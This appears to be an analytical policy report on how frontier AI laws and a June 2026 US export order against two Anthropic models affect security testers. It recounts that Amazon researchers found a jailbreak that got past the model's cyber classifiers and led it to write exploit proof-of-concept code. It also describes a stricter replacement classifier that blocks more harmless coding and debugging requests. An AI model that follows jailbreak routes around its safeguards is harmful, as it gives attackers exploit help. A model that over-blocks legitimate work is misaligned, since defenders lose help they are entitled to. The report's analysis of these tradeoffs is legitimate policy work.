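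In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity risk rating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The claim alone does not establish a violation, but it shows how SB 53 can put pressure on developers. Outsiders will use the law to challenge a developer they think is too lax about cyber risk, while testers whose requests are refused have no similar grounds for complaint under it.

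### Evidence from anti-hacking laws

There is better evidence that law can discourage security research, but it concerns laws that apply to the researchers themselves. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had faced legal risks in the United States or Britain, covering 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. They also interviewed eight professionals, including lawyers, who had together supported thousands of researchers. According to *Above the Parapets*, a disclose.io post about the study, the interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2026 and lasted 54 hours in all.

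The researchers described abandoning projects, cancelling talks and avoiding whole areas of work. Some found security flaws and kept them secret because they feared the consequences of reporting them. Three said someone had offered them "life-changing money" for their unreported flaws and their silence. One participant spent many months in prison.

These first-hand accounts show how legal risk can leave dangerous flaws unrepaired, but not how often this happens, because Park and Thomas chose people who had already faced legal risks. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) says that its data do not support numerical comparisons. disclose.io therefore overstates the evidence when it writes that researchers are hoarding flaws "at scale".

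The study is hard to apply to frontier AI laws mainly because those laws penalise developers, so a researcher loses at most some help from a model. She can rephrase her request, use an open model or do the work by hand, but she has no such alternatives when a criminal law restricts her work.

That comparison makes the frontier AI laws look milder, but developers may give in to legal pressure more easily than researchers do. Some of the people Park and Thomas interviewed continued despite the danger because they believed their work protected the public. A developer loses little by turning away a hospital's tester, so even a small legal risk might make it refuse. The study does not show how strong this effect would be.

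Its findings about universities are closer to AI developers' situation. Participants' experiences with their institutions' lawyers were more negative than positive, and one warned that these lawyers protect the university, not the researcher. A developer's lawyers also decide how much risk to accept for someone else's research. The comparison is imperfect because a university has its own reputation and staff to consider, while the developer may know nothing about the tester except what she typed.

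Participants named contract law as a source of risk far more often than any anti-hacking law, mainly because security research can break the terms of service of the system under study. People who use a hosted AI model also accept terms of service, and regardless of SB 53, the provider can suspend them for breaking those terms.

The study also gives some reason to doubt that a reassuring sentence in a statute would be enough. Participants told Pisaniello and colleagues that the copyright exemption for good-faith security research did not always end their worries, and they were unsure how long protections based on informal decisions or non-binding guidance would last. Developers' lawyers might be just as cautious about the sentence that disclose.io wants added to frontier AI laws.

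## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of their hacking ability. Security professionals who had written almost nothing to the drafters of the frontier AI laws objected within two days. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

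### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic explained at the launch. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers screened for risky requests, including those about hacking, and passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5, and at first only approved partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

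Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards took over in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, and the share was probably much higher for security professionals, as their complaints in the first days suggest. Before the launch, outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to help with a wide range of forbidden requests, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said at the time that it probably could not rule out such techniques completely.

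Amazon researchers then reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else.

At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the letter and notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time,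 so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

Lutnick restored access in two stages. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, after almost three weeks.

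According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government in the meantime to train a stricter classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to give officials early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's first letter easing the controls mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details.

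### Cyber weapon or ordinary repair work

Most of the government's reasons emerged in later remarks, some of them anonymous. David Sacks, the administration's former AI lead, claimed that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents this account alongside Anthropic's. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

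Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official also told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, perhaps within weeks. This argument for delay resembles the case for releasing a model to defenders first, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who already had it.

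Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed a few simple flaws and no special hacking ability. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who had helped negotiate the Wassenaar exemptions, gave the most detailed defence. Anthropic had privately shown her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published on the website of her company, Luta Security, she explained that the researchers had tested the models on code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. The models had helped repair the code and test the repairs, which defenders ask them to do every day. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this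 ability without making the models worse at defence.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that the disputed output was a proof of concept (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*). He acknowledged that such code can give attackers a blueprint, which was what worried officials. He and Moussouris were thinking of programmers who need the code to check a fix.

Moussouris is well placed to judge, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency she was criticising. But Anthropic chose her to review the paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, so other specialists could not check her reading. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the paper were ordinary, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have got from Fable 5 using the same method, because the underlying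 model was far better at hacking than Haiku 4.5.

Stamos pointed out that Amazon was not claiming Fable 5 could find every security bug in the Linux kernel. If the government had evidence of something worse, Lutnick did not include it in his letter. Officials may also have had concerns beyond Amazon's paper, since Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* mentions concerns about Chinese access to Mythos.

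### The open letter on transparent AI cyber protections

Stamos organised an open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet, and Kimi could do the work that had alarmed the government.

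Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, said these statements "contradict each other", according to SC Media. He is partly right, because if other models can do the same work, the order did little to stop attackers, but defenders could also switch to those models and lose little. Both claims can be true if Fable 5 was the best model for writing and repairing software in general, but many models could do the particular task in Amazon's paper. Anthropic's launch results support the claim about Fable 5's general ability. But on this reading, most defenders lost some speed and quality, which is much less than the "unilateral disarmament" in iTnews' summary of the letter, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

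Opus 4.8, which already handled the security requests that Fable 5 blocked, never went offline. Among defenders, the Glasswing partners, who had been using Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, probably lost the most. Approved American partners waited two weeks for permission to use it again, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest, including partners abroad. Korman noted that most defenders could not have used Mythos anyway.

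The signatories argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so attackers would soon have similar tools whatever Lutnick did. The British and American government tests support this argument for ordinary hacking but not for the hardest exploits. The signatories added, as a guess, that the Chinese government probably has better models than the public ones.

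Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, also opposed the order but criticized some of the letter's signatories. He wrote that they had earlier described Mythos as a threat and were now playing down what it could do. The two views are compatible, because a model can be dangerous in general and still do nothing dangerous in one test, though the letter would surprise a reader who had heard only the warnings.

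The letter ends with four conditions for future rules on AI, which Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* and SC Media both summarise:

- Regulators should rely on scientific evidence and consult industry and academia.
- They should make the rules through a democratic process.
- They should enforce them fairly and openly, and give companies "appropriate time" to fix a problem.
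- They should restrict models only as far as public safety requires.

The signatories were therefore asking for rules made in the open. They did not reject regulation as such, and iTnews reports that they disagreed about whether AI needs regulating at all. Citing the letter as the security profession's verdict on SB 53 misuses it. California's legislature passed that law after public hearings on a published text, which largely meets the second condition. The letter does not help to answer whether the law restricts models more than public safety requires, which disclose.io and the law's supporters dispute.

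Press reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. Defense One counted more than 30, Axios more than 40 by the evening of Sunday 14 June, and iTnews 42. SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Axios eventually reported nearly 150. The signatories included Joe Levy of Sophos, Chris Wysopal of Veracode and Abhishek Arya, who founded a Google project that searches open-source software for flaws.

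The list of signatories is much better evidence of what practitioners think than the handful of press comments on SB 1047, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues read the letter and declined to sign. Many signatories also run or work for companies that sell security products, and may use these models to build them.

### How the order differed from the frontier AI laws

| | June 2026 order | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code |
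|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A letter to one company under existing export regulations | Two state statutes, and a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act |
| Notice | Took effect at once | Three months from signing for SB 53 and nine for the amended RAISE Act; in Europe, a year between the start of the duties and the first possible fines |
| Threshold | None stated | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in the American laws; large-scale, sophisticated attacks in the code |
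| Chance to remedy | Disputed | Developers choose their own mitigations and review them before release |
| Effect on users | Everyone lost both models | Indirect, through the safeguards that developers choose |

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. US law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt counts as an export because the user never sees the model's parameters or code, and because the export-control bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

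Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, especially for the parameters and perhaps for outputs that would help someone carry out an attack. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it. One company sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

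Accounts conflict over how much warning Anthropic received. flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*, a blog post that draws on press reports, says that officials called the company at 1:30 p.m. on the day of the order and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. A White House official told Politico that the government imposed the controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". A source told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic at first insisted the problem was "not a real issue", but a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve it. Even by the government's account, Anthropic had hours to respond, whereas a developer under SB 53 had three months to prepare before its duties began.

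In a letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. Kessler later told Congress that the kind of letter used to impose the order did not require a review by other departments.

The missing threshold matters most to security testers. Anthropic said it knew of no harm from any of the jailbreaks reported to it. Under SB 53, a developer would consider a report like Amazon's in its risk assessment, but the report would fall far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. Lutnick acted on what malicious users might do with the model, and never published what level of ability he considered too high. A developer could not tell which proofs of concept its model could still write without prompting a similar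 order.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging such reports and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. The scale would help officials who have to decide quickly, but the companies writing it will be judging their own products.

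### Stricter safeguards after the order

During the suspension, Stamos told Axios, "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research." That was too pessimistic, since both models returned and Anthropic gave more security teams access to its strongest models in October. Moussouris's narrower prediction, that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, was largely right. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

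This is the clearest known case of government pressure leading a developer to block more legitimate work. Anthropic says it trained the classifier in response to the report behind the order, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone. The size of the effect is unknown because Anthropic did not say how many more legitimate requests the classifier blocks, and Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked requests.

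Moussouris had also claimed that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in Amazon's paper. If Anthropic's figure of 99% is accurate, the company did block it, but with the drawback she expected. Her follow-up, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, relies on Anthropic's own admission as evidence of that drawback. Its most memorable example of an oversensitive filter, a question about bees that set off the safeguards against biological weapons, is weak evidence about the new cyber classifier.

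She adds that every American developer is now under pressure to tighten its safeguards to avoid being the next target. The government's request that OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 gives this some support, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate before a release. However, none of this shows that another developer changed what its models refuse because of the order against Anthropic.

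The episode supports one part of disclose.io's argument, that a developer under government pressure may decide doubtful cases against the user. It does not show that SB 53, the RAISE Act or the European code has the same effect. The order put more pressure on Anthropic than SB 53 would, because it took the company's best model off the market worldwide, while a violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of at most $1 million. Anthropic did not mention any state or European law when it explained the new classifier, and the RAISE Act had not taken effect.

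Repealing those laws would not have prevented the order either. Anthropic has asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers and give defenders certainty about access, but a state cannot provide that certainty on its own. SB 53 had been in force for more than five months by 12 June, but it could not protect a tester in California from losing access under a federal export order.
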